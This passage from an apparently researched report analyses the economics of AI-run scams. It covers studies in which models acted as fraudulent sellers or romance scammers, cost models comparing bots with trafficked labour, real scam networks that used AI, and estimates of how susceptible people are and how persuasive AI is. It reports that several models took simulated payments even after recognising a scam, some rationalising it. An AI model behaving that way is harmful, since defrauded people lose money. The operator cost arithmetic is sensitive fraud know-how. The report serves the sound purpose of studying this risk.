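| Qwen 3.8 | 89 | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78 | 0 | 41 |
| Muse Spark Open | 58 | 0 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25 | 0 | 95 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 120 |

Grok refused every time. Muse usually played along or broke off to warn the buyer. Opus rarely refused, but it usually changed the offer to an honest one with payment on delivery. GPT took money from the three easier buyers and gave in only to the guarded one. Sonnet gave in to the guarded buyer every time and to easier buyers in 11 conversations. The sellers that did best against the guarded buyer made up names and phone numbers, so asking for a phone number is weak protection.

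Recognising the scam helped, but not reliably. In 472 conversations the seller treated the exchange as a possible scam in its reasoning or messages, and in 133 of those it took the money anyway. Sonnet was the seller in 65 of the 133. In one case Sonnet reasoned that the arrangement looked legitimate because it did intend to deliver, which is where Squire's title comes from.

For an operator, the average across models hardly matters. One willing model is enough, and several of the ten were willing nearly every time.

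The 61% payment rate is very weak evidence of how people would behave, because Squire told every buyer to want the furniture and made a quarter of them credulous. The guarded buyers paid in 50 of their 300 conversations, so the rate would have been 17% if all the buyers had been guarded. The conversations would still have cost only about 9 cents per payment, assuming those with guarded buyers cost the average amount.

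Another problem is that the same model played both seller and buyer, so the design can't show whether Kimi's high score means it is a persuasive seller, an easily persuaded buyer, or both. The buyers also knew they were in a simulation, and at least once a buyer dismissed a genuine warning as an attempt to tamper with its instructions, a mistake a person would not make. Squire says explicitly that she measured willingness, not persuasive ability, and the evidence on willingness and price is good.

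### Running the scam from first message to bank details

A romance scam is harder for a model to run than a three-turn chat. In *Cheap Date?*, Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026) built an artificial online world to test whether AI agents could run a romance scam from start to finish, and at what cost. Frontier models' safeguards held, and very small models weren't capable enough to run the scam alone. Moderately sized open-source models complied and were capable enough, and they cut the cost by more than 90% compared with human labour in scam centres.

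EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026) reports that researchers tested 19 models ten times each in a setting that linked a dating site, a social network and an email service. A run was complete when the agent emailed the target to request a bank transfer and included the payment details. Agents completed 21 of the 190 runs (11%), all of them using open-source models. Since each model had only ten runs, at least three models must have succeeded.

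The successful runs cost about 20 cents each in model use, and the average run cost about 30 cents. If that average covers all 190 runs, the experiment cost about $57, or $2.70 per completed scam. A practised operator would stop using the models that never completed a scam, so their cost per completed scam would be between 20 cents and $2.70.

Like Squire's buyers, the targets were artificial, and the researchers had programmed them to comply. The trials measured whether an agent could navigate the sites, keep up the story and reach the request for money, but not whether it could persuade anyone. The agents also didn't face reluctant targets or account bans, both of which the researchers suggest testing next.

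The two studies seem to disagree about frontier models. GPT and Sonnet took simulated money in most of Squire's conversations, whereas no closed model reached the last step in *Cheap Date?*. The tasks probably explain much of this. Squire's sellers were given what could pass for an ordinary marketplace sale, while the task of moving someone from a dating site to a bank transfer reveals the whole fraud. Neither study alone shows whether frontier safeguards stop fraud, but the safeguards seem to work better when the task reveals more of it.

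A compound may not need a model that will carry out the whole scam. Its senior staff take over before the money moves, so a model that writes affectionate messages but refuses to ask for a transfer could still do much of the work of the 260 people who handle the earlier conversations. The insiders' daily use of ChatGPT is consistent with this. Counting only completed scams, as Francis and colleagues do, therefore understates how useful a closed model could be to an operation whose staff still ask for the money themselves.

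An operator can download an open model and run it privately, with no provider able to watch the conversations or close the account. *Cheap Date?* suggests that open models are now good enough to run the scam, at least against a target who cooperates.

### Why trafficked labour used to be cheaper

In late 2024 and 2025, insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers cost less than AI. By December 2026, Francis and colleagues had found AI to be cheaper by a factor of ten or more. These claims can both be right, since costs may have changed in between.

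Part of the explanation is that providers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word, for both what the model reads and what it writes. Before each reply in a long conversation, the model has to read its instructions, some record of the relationship so far and the latest messages, so a reply of a dozen words can require thousands of words of reading. The agent that Gressel and colleagues built for their own trust experiment limited this reading by condensing each day's chat into a summary, but it still had to reread the summaries.

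Suppose a scam compound spends $300 a month on a worker who keeps up 100 conversations and sends each person ten messages a day. In this invented example, each conversation costs $3 a month. A bot holding the same conversation would send 300 messages a month, and might read 5,000 tokens and write 50 for each one.

| | Cost of one conversation for a month |
|---|---|
| Worker with 100 conversations | $3.00 |
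| Bot, at $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written | $4.73 |
| Bot, at one-fifteenth of those prices | $0.32 |

The bot costs more than the worker at the higher prices and about 90% less at the lower prices. Reading accounts for about 95% of the bot's cost, which is why a romance costs so much more than a furniture sale.

The comparison depends on how many conversations a worker can handle. If a worker handled 20 instead of 100, each conversation would cost $15, and the bot would have been cheaper even at the higher prices. So the insiders' remark makes most sense if their workers handled many conversations at once, as Koorimannil did, or cost the compound very little.

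Workers in scam compounds probably cost their employers very little. The compounds keep them in debt and recover part of their wages by charging inflated prices for daily necessities. One insider told Gressel and colleagues of a bill for "breathing seaside air". The compounds also use violence to enforce quotas. No legitimate call centre could match their labour costs, so comparing AI with ordinary wages would make it look cheaper than compound labour before it was.

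The models also improved. In 2024 a cheap model that could sustain a romance by itself may not have existed, and a compound that wanted to automate one would have had to pay for a leading model and hire people to build the software around it. *Cheap Date?* indicates that mid-sized open models can now do this. The improvement probably matters more than the fall in price, because a model that loses track of the conversation after three days isn't worth using, however cheap it is.

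It is much clearer that automation saves money than how much it saves. Francis and colleagues did not time real relationships, and the 20-cent figure covers only model use. Even if AI replaced the whole front end of the Myanmar division for free, the staff bill would fall by only 87%, assuming everyone there cost the same. The closers probably earn more than the people they supervise, so the actual drop would be smaller. Saving more than 90% on the entire operation would require automating some of the senior work as well.

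These figures also qualify the previous section's comparison of a $20 failed conversation with a five-cent one. If a compound's labour costs something like $3 for a month of conversation, automation cuts that cost by far less than 400-fold. People who never had captive workers, such as a lone scammer who used to do all the typing, save the most. The profit condition changes very quickly for them, so automation may affect fraud more by drawing in newcomers than by changing how established syndicates behave.

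### Costs that cheap tokens leave in place

Conversation is one item in the budget. For an operation that contacts many people and gets money from a few, the cost of a victim is roughly

**cost per victim = (account cost + conversation cost) per person contacted ÷ conversion rate + cost of closing and moving the money**

The first part grows quickly when victims are rare, because each one has to cover the cost of everybody who didn't pay.

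Gressel and colleagues report that workers often set up dating and social media profiles with IDs costing $70 to $100. If an ID costs $85 and the account reaches 1,000 people before the platform shuts it down, the account costs 8.5 cents per person. A short conversation like those in Squire's experiment adds 1.5 cents, for a total of 10 cents. If 1 person in 1,000 pays, each victim costs the operator $100, excluding the cost of securing the payment.

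If the conversation were free, each victim would still cost $85. If instead the platform closed the account after 100 people, each victim would cost $865. If a human spent $20 of labour on each person, each victim would cost about $20,000. Replacing the human therefore saves this operator an enormous amount, but further falls in token prices would save almost nothing. After that, the cost per victim depends mainly on how long an account lasts.

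The table sets out the main items. The evidence is uneven, and the costs without prices may be the largest.

| Cost | What makes it grow | Evidence on price | Effect of cheaper AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Number and length of chats | 1.5 cents for a marketplace chat (Squire); about 20 cents for a completed romance run (*Cheap Date?*) | Falls directly |
| Accounts and identities | Bans | $70–$100 per ID (Gressel and colleagues) | Little, unless AI also helps to run accounts |
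| Fake investment site | Takedowns | A little over $200 for a copy, according to one trafficking survivor | Already small |
| Closers | People who reach the last stage | Part of the senior 13% in one division | Small so far |
| Receiving and laundering money | Money taken, accounts frozen | No reliable price | Indirect |
| Protection from the authorities | Size and visibility of the site | No reliable price | Falls if the operation needs fewer buildings and workers |

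Even the cost of accounts may fall. In July 2026 the security firm Human Security warned that AI was making it much easier to start a phone farm, a collection of phones that one operator uses to run many accounts (reported in Muncaster, 2026, *Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem*). The firm has a commercial interest in the problem, but the warning is plausible because running hundreds of accounts is tedious work that software does well.

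*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists slow responses, unconvincing personas and access to delivery infrastructure among the limits on automated fraud. The first two depend partly on how much an operation spends. Compounds already use face-swapping software, and sometimes a human stand-in, for short video calls, because a target who has been texting for weeks will eventually want to see someone.

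Closers are scarce in a different way: if automation doubled the number of trusting targets, the same few dozen senior staff would have twice as many people to close. The operation could hire more closers, rush each close, or pursue only the richest targets. Insiders insisted that this stage was too important to hand to a machine, since one mistake wastes weeks of work. As long as they think so, a failed close still takes up human time, and the operation still has a reason to screen targets, however cheap its opening conversations are. It would then screen for people who are worth a closer's time rather than for people who are likely to respond.

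Moving the money is another cost. Satyam and colleagues note that many mule accounts belong to people whom criminals recruited through job offers or romance scams, and who don't know what they are part of. A bot that is good at befriending strangers could recruit mules as well as victims, so cheap conversation may slightly lower this cost.

Scam operations also have to launder what they steal. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that criminals moved more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years. Amerhauser and Goodwin list money and political protection among six things that allow scam centres to flourish. Neither depends on what a message costs. Of the two, automation could reduce only the need for protection, because a server doesn't require dormitories, guards or tolerant local police. Gressel and colleagues say this resilience to raids is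 one of the syndicates' reasons for automating, so a crackdown on compounds could push some syndicates towards bots.

The risk of arrest adds less to operating costs than one might expect. The same paper cites a figure of fewer than 0.05% of perpetrators caught. Operators' losses from detection come mostly from closed accounts and frozen funds, and tend to rise with volume.

### Automation in known operations

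If automated romance is as cheap as *Cheap Date?* suggests, it should appear in real cases. One case in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), published in September, is a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud users. According to KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*, Anthropic traced the network to an operation in China that used AI to help build more than 20 apps and fill them with invented people. Over 4,700 AI personas interacted with at least 25,000 people, and produced about 2.36 million messages in two weeks.

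That is about 94 messages per person, or nearly seven a day. If each worker typed 1,000 messages a day, as in the invented example above, the operator would have needed about 170 workers to type them all. At the example's lower token prices, the messages would have cost about $2,500.

Operators who own the dating apps also avoid what looked like the largest cost in the budget, because they don't have to worry about bans on their fake profiles. They have to attract users instead and keep the apps available for download, but the people who sign up have already selected themselves by looking for a partner.

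Koorimannil's records show that one trafficked man using AI software targeted about 50,000 people in a month. The apps reached 25,000 in two weeks, almost the same rate. Reaching strangers was already cheap, but the apps could also give each of them sustained attention, which one man could not do for 50,000 people.

The Cambodian case suggests the opposite. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation*, published on July 31, 2026, describes a group that used ChatGPT for investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* places the group in Poipet, a city that earlier reports had linked to scam compounds. According to the article, the group used the model to write messages and invent personas. The group also used it to make posters for fake jobs,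 which were probably bait for trafficking, and to keep records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions.

Here AI was helping to recruit and control the workers it is expected to replace, and an operation that had already replaced them wouldn't need any of that. The Associated Press also found at least 25 new compounds deep inside Myanmar since a crackdown in autumn 2025, so some criminal groups were still paying for buildings to house human scammers well into 2026. These groups may be slow to change, or they may know something about the cost of real conversations that a simulation with cooperative targets can't capture. Fully automated operations may also be harder to find, since they have no compound to photograph and, if they run open models, no provider to report them.

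In Herley's example of 20 stories, a scammer with only one story can't fool people who would fall for a different one. But OpenAI says criminal groups rarely stick to one type of scam. A group that runs four kinds already uses human labour to fool some of those people, so a bot that can change its story adds less for the group than for a lone scammer with one story.

The conversion rate is unknown in both cases. OpenAI said there was evidence of hundreds of people losing thousands of dollars to the Cambodian group, but couldn't say how many victims there were or how much the group took. For the dating apps, KSL reports the number of people and messages but not how many people paid. The apps had 25 victims in that fortnight if 1 in 1,000 people paid, and 1,250 if 1 in 20 did.

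## Estimating how many people are susceptible to fraud

Nobody outside the dating-app network knows how many of its users paid. Researchers now have fair estimates of what a conversation costs, but they have so far only guessed at the density of susceptible people. The evidence comes from response rates to mass messages, victim surveys, and complaints to banks and authorities, none of which measures that density directly.

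### What response rates measure

The most complete record of a mass campaign dates from 2008, when researchers got inside Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. Storm's controllers unknowingly passed their instructions through machines the researchers ran, so the researchers could replace the links in outgoing emails with links to harmless copies of the advertised websites. One copy was an online pharmacy that failed at checkout, which let the researchers count how many people tried to pay without charging anyone.

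The pharmacy campaign that Herley used as his example of a cheap mass attack sent about 348 million emails, and 28 people tried to buy something. The conversion rate depends on whether one divides by emails sent or by a smaller number, such as emails delivered.

| Divided by | Number | One attempted purchase per |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 347.6 million | 12.4 million |
| Different addresses | 213.8 million | 7.6 million |
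| Emails that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82.7 million | 3 million |
| Visitors to the site | 10,522 | 376 |

None of these figures is the share of people who would buy pills from a spammer. Mail servers refused about three quarters of the emails, and in tests with Gmail, Yahoo and Hotmail accounts almost none of the spam reached an inbox. The figure of 1 in 12.4 million therefore mostly reflects spam filtering and is too low. The figure of 1 in 376 is too high because it counts only people who had already chosen to visit the site.

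Storm also sent fake electronic postcards that asked people to download a program. About 1 email in 265,000 led someone to run the researchers' harmless version, which is 47 times the pharmacy rate. People are far more willing to run a program than to pay, because running one takes a few seconds and costs nothing.

More recent figures are per person instead of per email. In 2022 Britain's Office for National Statistics published a survey on phishing, which is the use of messages that imitate a trusted sender to get personal information. Computer Weekly reported that 3% of recipients in England and Wales had replied or clicked on a link, and 11% of those had given information that a fraudster could use, or about 1 recipient in 300. The survey could only cover messages that people suspected were phishing, so it missed anyone who never realised. It also measured how many people gave away information,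 which often leads to no loss.

Heiding and Lermen (2025, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*) tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers in California, with help from Reuters journalists. Each volunteer received one to three emails with a unique link, and anyone who clicked went straight to a page explaining the study. Twelve people (11%) clicked, a rate of about 4.5% per email across the 268 emails. Because the sample was small, the true share of similar volunteers who would click could be anywhere from about 6% to 18%.

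The volunteers knew they had joined a study of email behaviour, which may have made them more careful than usual. But one of the emails offered a free coffee, and clicking on that is very different from losing savings. If 11% of those who clicked had then given information, the rate in the ONS survey, about 1.2% of the volunteers would have done so. The experiment also had no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show whether AI made the messages more effective.

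There is no comparable rate for text scams. According to *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), a statement to Congress by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, people reporting fraud in 2025 named text messages more often than any other contact method. This could be because texts work well, or only because fraudsters send a great many of them.

### What victim counts leave out

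Victim counts have a different gap. They show how many people lost money but not how many the fraudsters contacted. In the terms of the harm identity:

**victims per adult = share of adults contacted × density among them × success rate among the viable**

The victim rate is a lower bound on the density of viable people, because fraudsters don't contact everyone or win over every viable person they reach. Suppose 1 adult in 10,000 loses money to a scam in a year. If fraudsters contacted half of all adults at random and won over a fifth of the viable people they reached, they won over a tenth of all viable people. The density is then ten times the victim rate, or 1 in 1,000.

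Crime surveys can provide a minimum estimate, but only after excluding fraud that involved no persuasion. The ONS estimated that there were 4.5 million incidents of fraud in England and Wales in the year to June 2026, among about 49 million people aged 16 or over. Of these incidents, 2.8 million were bank and credit account fraud, usually the misuse of someone's card or account details. In a more detailed release for the year to March 2025, the ONS found that 79% of fraud incidents involved no contact between victim and offender, so a persuasive bot would have no part in them. The remaining 21% came to about 880,000 incidents that year, or one for every 56 adults. The survey doesn't cover care homes, and some people never find out they were deceived or won't admit it to an interviewer.

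Official complaints capture far fewer incidents than the survey. Report Fraud, the national reporting service, received 348,944 reports directly in the year to June 2026, about 1 for every 13 incidents in the survey. In the United States, the FTC counted 3 million fraud reports in 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion. The FBI received just over 1 million complaints about internet crime of all kinds, with losses of nearly $21 billion, according to Banner Press' *Cryptocurrency and AI scams bilk Americans of billions* (2026). The FBI shares some of its data with the FTC, so adding the two totals would count some losses twice.

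The FTC's (2025) report on older consumers estimates how much fraud goes unreported, using research that compared customer records from nine FTC court cases with the complaints the agency had received. In cases with an average loss under $1,000, 2.0% of the victims had complained, compared with 6.7% in cases with a higher average loss. Applying those rates to all losses reported for 2024 raises the total from $12.8 billion to $195.9 billion. Assuming that everyone who lost $10,000 or more did complain lowers it to $31.3 billion.

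That sixfold difference depends entirely on the largest losses, and none of the nine cases had an average loss as high as $10,000. *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), from the Consumer Federation of America, a campaign group, gives a figure for 2025 that falls inside the FTC's range for 2024. The report scales up the FBI's complaint total, so its figure isn't an independent check.

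Complaint data suggests that the typical fraud victim loses much more than most victims do. Among people who reported a loss to the FTC's database in 2024, the 13% who lost at least $10,000 accounted for 93% of the total. In the ONS survey, 70% of incidents with a loss cost the victim under £250, and only 1% cost £10,000 or more. Some of the difference comes from the card fraud in the survey, but people are also more likely to complain when they have lost a lot.

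The share of people who are susceptible depends on how much money the operator wants from each victim. The survey implies about one fraud incident with a loss for every 16 adults, but only about one with a loss of £10,000 or more for every 1,600 adults. A scam compound with a few dozen closers, the staff who get victims to pay, is looking for people who would lose £10,000 or more.

### Who is at risk, and how strongly

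Age matters, but older people are not consistently the most likely victims of fraud. The FTC found that Americans aged 60 and over reported losing money to fraud at a lower rate than younger adults. The ONS included age in its statistical model of who becomes a victim, but does not list it among the characteristics that made a difference. Eastern Eye's *Half of adults in England and Wales receive phishing messages* reports that people aged 35 to 44 were the most likely to reply or click in the phishing survey, at 4.8%. A separate poll of adults in England and Wales, described in Police Professional's *People more worried about being victims of online fraud than other crimes*, found that 22% had been victims of online fraud at some time. The figure was highest among those aged 18 to 24, at 27%, even though they have had the fewest years in which to be defrauded.

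Whether older or younger Americans are more likely to report a loss depends on the type of fraud. Allowing for population size, older Americans were five times as likely as younger ones to report a loss to a tech support scam, 2.7 times as likely for prize and lottery scams, and 39% more likely for romance scams. They were less likely to report losses to online shopping, investment and job scams.

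Figures from Lloyds, one of Britain's largest banks, show a similarly modest age effect for romance scams. The Independent reported that 55- to 64-year-olds made up 20% of the bank's romance-scam victims in the year to July 2025, and 65- to 74-year-olds made up 18%. Both groups are over-represented, since they are roughly 16% and 12% of British adults. But 62% of the victims belonged to neither group. The comparison is rough because Lloyds customers may be older or younger than British adults overall.

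Older victims lose more money. Their median reported loss to the FTC in 2024 was $900, and $1,650 among people aged 80 and over. According to CyberScoop, people over 60 filed 201,000 complaints with the FBI in 2025, about a fifth of the total, but suffered about 37% of the losses. Older people have often had longer to save. In Herley's model, age seems to raise the gain from a victim more reliably than the density of viable targets. An operator with expensive closers would prefer older people even if they were no easier to fool.

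Authorities may also learn of some of the worst cases only from someone other than the victim. A relative, carer or other third party filed about 16% of the reports for people aged 80 and over, and the median loss in those reports was $6,000. Cognitive decline could explain part of this, but relatives may also step in only when the loss is large.

The evidence is weaker than commonly assumed for other risk factors, such as loneliness, cognitive decline, a recent shock like a bereavement, having nobody to consult, and having been defrauded before. The ONS model measures none of these directly. It covers age, sex, ethnic group, marital status, disability, education, occupation and household income. With the model's other variables held constant, the odds of fraud were higher among women and disabled people, lower among people with no qualifications than among graduates, and lower in the poorest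 households than in the richest. The lower odds are most likely due to exposure, since people with more money have more accounts and buy more things. Because most of the incidents involved no contact with the fraudster, the model predicts whose card details get stolen at least as much as who can be persuaded.

Scammers sometimes keep their victims from consulting anyone. Lloyds Bank's *The seven words that reveal you're talking to a scammer* describes a customer, Helen, who believed she was helping the police with an investigation. The caller told her not to contact her bank or talk to anyone. Over five months she bought gold eight times and handed it over, losing £188,000. Older people caught up in similar scams tell the FTC staff who phone them that legal threats made them act before they could ask family or friends. A survey that asked Helen beforehand whether she had people to turn to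 might have recorded no risk.

Previous victimization is also hard to interpret because a high rate of repeat victims could have more than one cause. One of the people who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's experiment was an 85-year-old retired physician who had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the payment. People like him may be unusually susceptible. They may also receive more attempts, because scammers sell one another lists of past victims.

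Even a strong risk factor would be a poor way to find victims. Suppose loneliness triples the chance that someone is viable, and 10% of people are lonely. Lonely people would then make up 25% of viable people and about 10% of everyone else, a ratio of 2.5. In the earlier example, a human scammer who lost $20 on each dead end needed a ratio of 100. Combining three independent factors of the same strength gives a ratio of about 16, but only 1 person in 1,000 has all three, and an operator who contacted only that group would miss more than 98% of viable people.

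### Lasting traits and passing states

Susceptibility can come from a trait that lasts for years, such as a trusting temperament, or from temporary circumstances. A person waiting for a parcel may believe a text about a delivery fee, then delete the same text a week later. Grief, illness or a lost job may leave someone open to an approach for months. The ONS figures fit the idea that timing matters. Where the offender and victim had been in contact, the most common reason was buying or selling something online (25%), and another 7% of contacts concerned a delivery.

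The effect of repeated contact depends on whether the same people remain viable targets over time. In a hypothetical population of 10 million, 1,000 people are viable at any moment, either the same 1,000 all year or a different 1,000 each month. A weak persuader contacts everyone once a month and wins over 10% of those who are viable at the time.

| | Same people all year | Different people each month |
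|---|---|---|
| Viable on any given day | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Viable at some point in the year | 1,000 | 12,000 |
| Victims in the first wave | 100 | 100 |
| Victims in the twelfth wave | 31 | 100 |
| Victims in all twelve waves | 718 | 1,200 |

A researcher who measured the density of susceptible people on one day would get 1 in 10,000 in both populations. Over the year, the density is still 1 in 10,000 in the first population but about 1 in 830 in the second. A density therefore means little unless the period it covers is given.

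In the first population, repeated attempts also produce new victims even though susceptibility never changes, because a weak persuader misses most viable people on each attempt. A rising total of victims therefore doesn't prove that people pass in and out of vulnerability. The number of new victims per wave is more informative, since it falls when the operator keeps going back to the same people and holds steady when new ones keep becoming viable. This assumes that people who resist once are no warier the next time. If they are warier, later waves produce fewer victims in the first population, while the second is unaffected.

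A persuader that won over every viable person would get 1,000 victims from its first wave in either population. After that, it would get none from the first population and another 1,000 every month from the second, but only if it reached people while they were viable.

Real populations are presumably a mixture, and nobody has measured the proportions. Heiding and Lermen sent most of their volunteers more than one email, which might have helped measure them, and no volunteer clicked twice. But those who clicked learned immediately that the email was a test, so they had good reason to be careful with the next one.

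Victim numbers can also change much faster than people's characters. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the British banking industry's trade body, covers payments that victims were deceived into making themselves. Romance-scam cases rose from 2,325 in 2020 to 6,335 in 2025. Cases in which the criminal posed as the police or a bank fell from 29,406 in 2021 to 6,016 in 2025, which UK Finance credits to public campaigns and warnings during payment. An estimate from 2021 would therefore be badly out of date, although the density of susceptible people may not have fallen as much as the cases did, because fraudsters may have moved to other stories.

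Scams can also prolong the vulnerability they exploit. Romance scam victims made an average of 9.7 payments each, so whatever made them susceptible lasted well beyond the first payment. Even a short payment delay could prevent the loss for someone whose vulnerability would pass in a day or two.

### A range for each type of fraud

The UK Finance figures are the best starting point for a range because they cover people who sent the money themselves and separate the types of fraud. Dividing the 2025 cases on personal accounts by roughly 55 million British adults gives a lower bound on the share of adults susceptible to each type. This bound is slightly imprecise because the figures count a person with two defrauded accounts twice and exclude money sent by other routes, such as cash or card payments.

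Correcting for under-reporting is harder. Applying the FTC's reporting rate of 6.7% would mean multiplying the bank cases by 15, but British victims have more reason to tell their bank, because it may refund them. The ONS survey is a better check. It implies about 600,000 incidents a year of advance fee fraud and "other" fraud, a group that includes investment scams, or one for every 80 adults. That is about ten times the rate of bank cases for romance, investment, advance fee and impersonation scams combined, which is one for every 810 adults. The two sets of categories don't match exactly, and the survey includes incidents with no loss, so a tenfold correction is probably too large overall. It could still be too small for romance scams if their victims are more ashamed than most and so report less. Purchase scams, in which the goods never arrive, don't need this correction because the survey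 gives a figure directly. It implies 1.1 million incidents of consumer and retail fraud, or one for every 45 adults.

The last column is a judgement, based on the assumption that each year fraudsters reach and deceive only a tenth of the people who would fall for that type of scam.

| Type of fraud | Average loss per case | Reported cases (floor) | Corrected for under-reporting | If fraudsters also miss 9 in 10 viable people |
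|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | £620 | 1 in 320 | 1 in 45 | 1 in 5 |
| Advance fee | £2,400 | 1 in 2,300 | 1 in 230 | 1 in 23 |
| Impersonation of other organisations | £1,800 | 1 in 3,100 | 1 in 310 | 1 in 31 |
| Investment | £14,000 | 1 in 3,800 | 1 in 380 | 1 in 38 |
| Romance | £6,100 | 1 in 8,700 | 1 in 870 | 1 in 87 |
| Impersonation of police or bank | £8,800 | 1 in 9,700 | 1 in 970 | 1 in 97 |

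A defensible range for romance fraud is therefore about 1 in 9,000 to 1 in 90 over a year, with 1 in 900 as a working figure. More complaint data wouldn't narrow this hundredfold range much, because the largest unknown is how many people fraudsters contacted. The high figure for purchase scams is plausible because almost anyone who shops online could pay a convincing fake seller. Romance-baiting scams don't have their own row, and banks may record them as either romance or investment fraud. The FBI put American losses in 2025 at $8.6 billion for investment fraud, compared with $929 million for romance and similar confidence scams.

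These annual figures cover every story fraudsters told and every attempt they made, so one operator sending one wave would find fewer viable people. If vulnerability to romance fraud typically lasted a month, the working figure of 1 in 870 over a year would be about 1 in 10,000 at any given time, which matches the higher of Herley's guesses for the Nigerian scam. That density is far too low for the human scammer in the earlier example to profit from pursuing everyone, but well above the 1 in 40,000 the five-cent bot needed. If the reported cases were the whole problem, the density at any given time would be nearer 1 in 100,000, and even the bot would have to screen its targets.

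## Measuring what greater persuasive skill adds

A strong persuader should win over more of the viable people it reaches. But no ethical experiment can measure skill at fraud, because researchers would have to take people's savings. Instead, they have measured how well AI systems change volunteers' opinions or get them to do small things, such as signing a petition or installing an app. These experiments can at least show how many times better a strong persuader does than a weak one when both talk to the same kind of people.

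### What makes one model more persuasive than another

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the participants' final ratings with those of a control group that nobody had tried to persuade.

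The models ranged from very small open ones to the leading systems of the time. The researchers also varied the models' training, their instructions, and whether the models had information about the person being persuaded.

| What changed | Extra movement in opinion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power used to train the model | 1.59 |
| Persuasion training, open models | 2.32 |
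| Persuasion training, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Information about the person | 0.43 |

Model size had a clear effect on persuasion among open models that the researchers had all trained for conversation in the same way, but no detectable effect among models that companies had trained by their own methods. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were probably much larger, and more than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which moved them by 8.6 points.

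The researchers tried two kinds of persuasion training. The first trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first study, and it made no detectable difference. The second used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, a separate system that predicts how far a reply will change the person's mind. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. The figures in the table are for this second method, which may have helped commercial models less because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much.

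Instructing models to use facts made them 27% more persuasive than the plain instruction did. Some instructions based on psychological research, including one to appeal to the person's moral values, did worse than the plain one. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training, instructions and personal information would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination they tested.

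Even the format made only a moderate difference. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. The gap was smaller in *Just the Facts* (2026), where AI argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed. A conversation reduced belief by 12.5 points and a single tailored message by 10.3. An operator who can afford only single messages would therefore lose perhaps a fifth to a third of the effect per person, at least on opinions.

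### When a small model catches up

Persuasion training raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9. This matched the effect of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was far larger and more expensive to run.

This suggests that an operator may not have to choose between cheap conversations and skilled ones. In the comparison at the start of this report, the strong persuader's conversations cost a thousand times as much as the weak one's. That is realistic if the skill comes from an expert's time, but if it comes from training, most of the cost is paid only once. If the training costs $100,000, it adds $100 to the cost of each conversation for an operator who holds a thousand, and ten cents for one who holds a million. If somebody publishes the trained model, other operators can use it without paying for the training.

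The reward model that chose the small model's replies was a version of GPT-4o, so the cheap model depended on an expensive one for every reply. Writing and scoring 12 drafts also costs more than writing one. An operator could probably train an open model to do the scoring, but Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test that.

Training also requires tens of thousands of conversations with known results. A fraudster working at high volume collects these just by operating, while one who pursues a few hundred wealthy people never will. Volume can therefore produce skill, which makes it still harder to treat the two as alternatives.

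Later experiments have found modest differences between leading models. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. In their first experiment, conversations raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 18.8 to 22.4 percentage points, depending on the model. A short campaign video with a human advocate raised it by 13.5 points. The instruction to use facts, copied word for word from the 2025 study, made GPT-4.1 less persuasive, so an operator can't assume that a technique that works for one model will work for another.

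*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) compared five models at steering people towards particular products and found no significant differences between them, but with groups of about 80 people, it could easily have missed a difference. When the models had to steer people subtly, their success rates ranged from 28.7% to 50.6%.

### How far AI is ahead of people

The gap between AI and human persuaders is wider than the gap between one leading model and another. In a 2026 contest that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between AI and human experts, ordinary people recruited online moved opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters by 8.3. AI moved opinions by about 12.9 points, nearly three times the effect of ordinary people, while elite debaters had less than twice that effect.

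Individual talent made surprisingly little difference. The highest of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was 9.9 points, for a debater who had received extra coaching.

AI's advantage seems to come from the number of checkable claims it makes. It made about 37 per conversation, or 12 when it had to write at human length and speed. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and whether participants thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to whether it had. This suggests that a fraudster whose whole story is false may not be at much of a disadvantage.

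The gap between the AI and human persuaders was slightly wider when money was at stake. Participants received a £1 bonus, and either a professional fundraiser or Claude Opus 4.6 tried to persuade them to give some of it to Save the Children. The fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. But the AI increased the share of people who gave anything by only 6 percentage points more than the fundraisers did. That difference matters more than the average donation to an operator who needs a yes from someone who would otherwise refuse.

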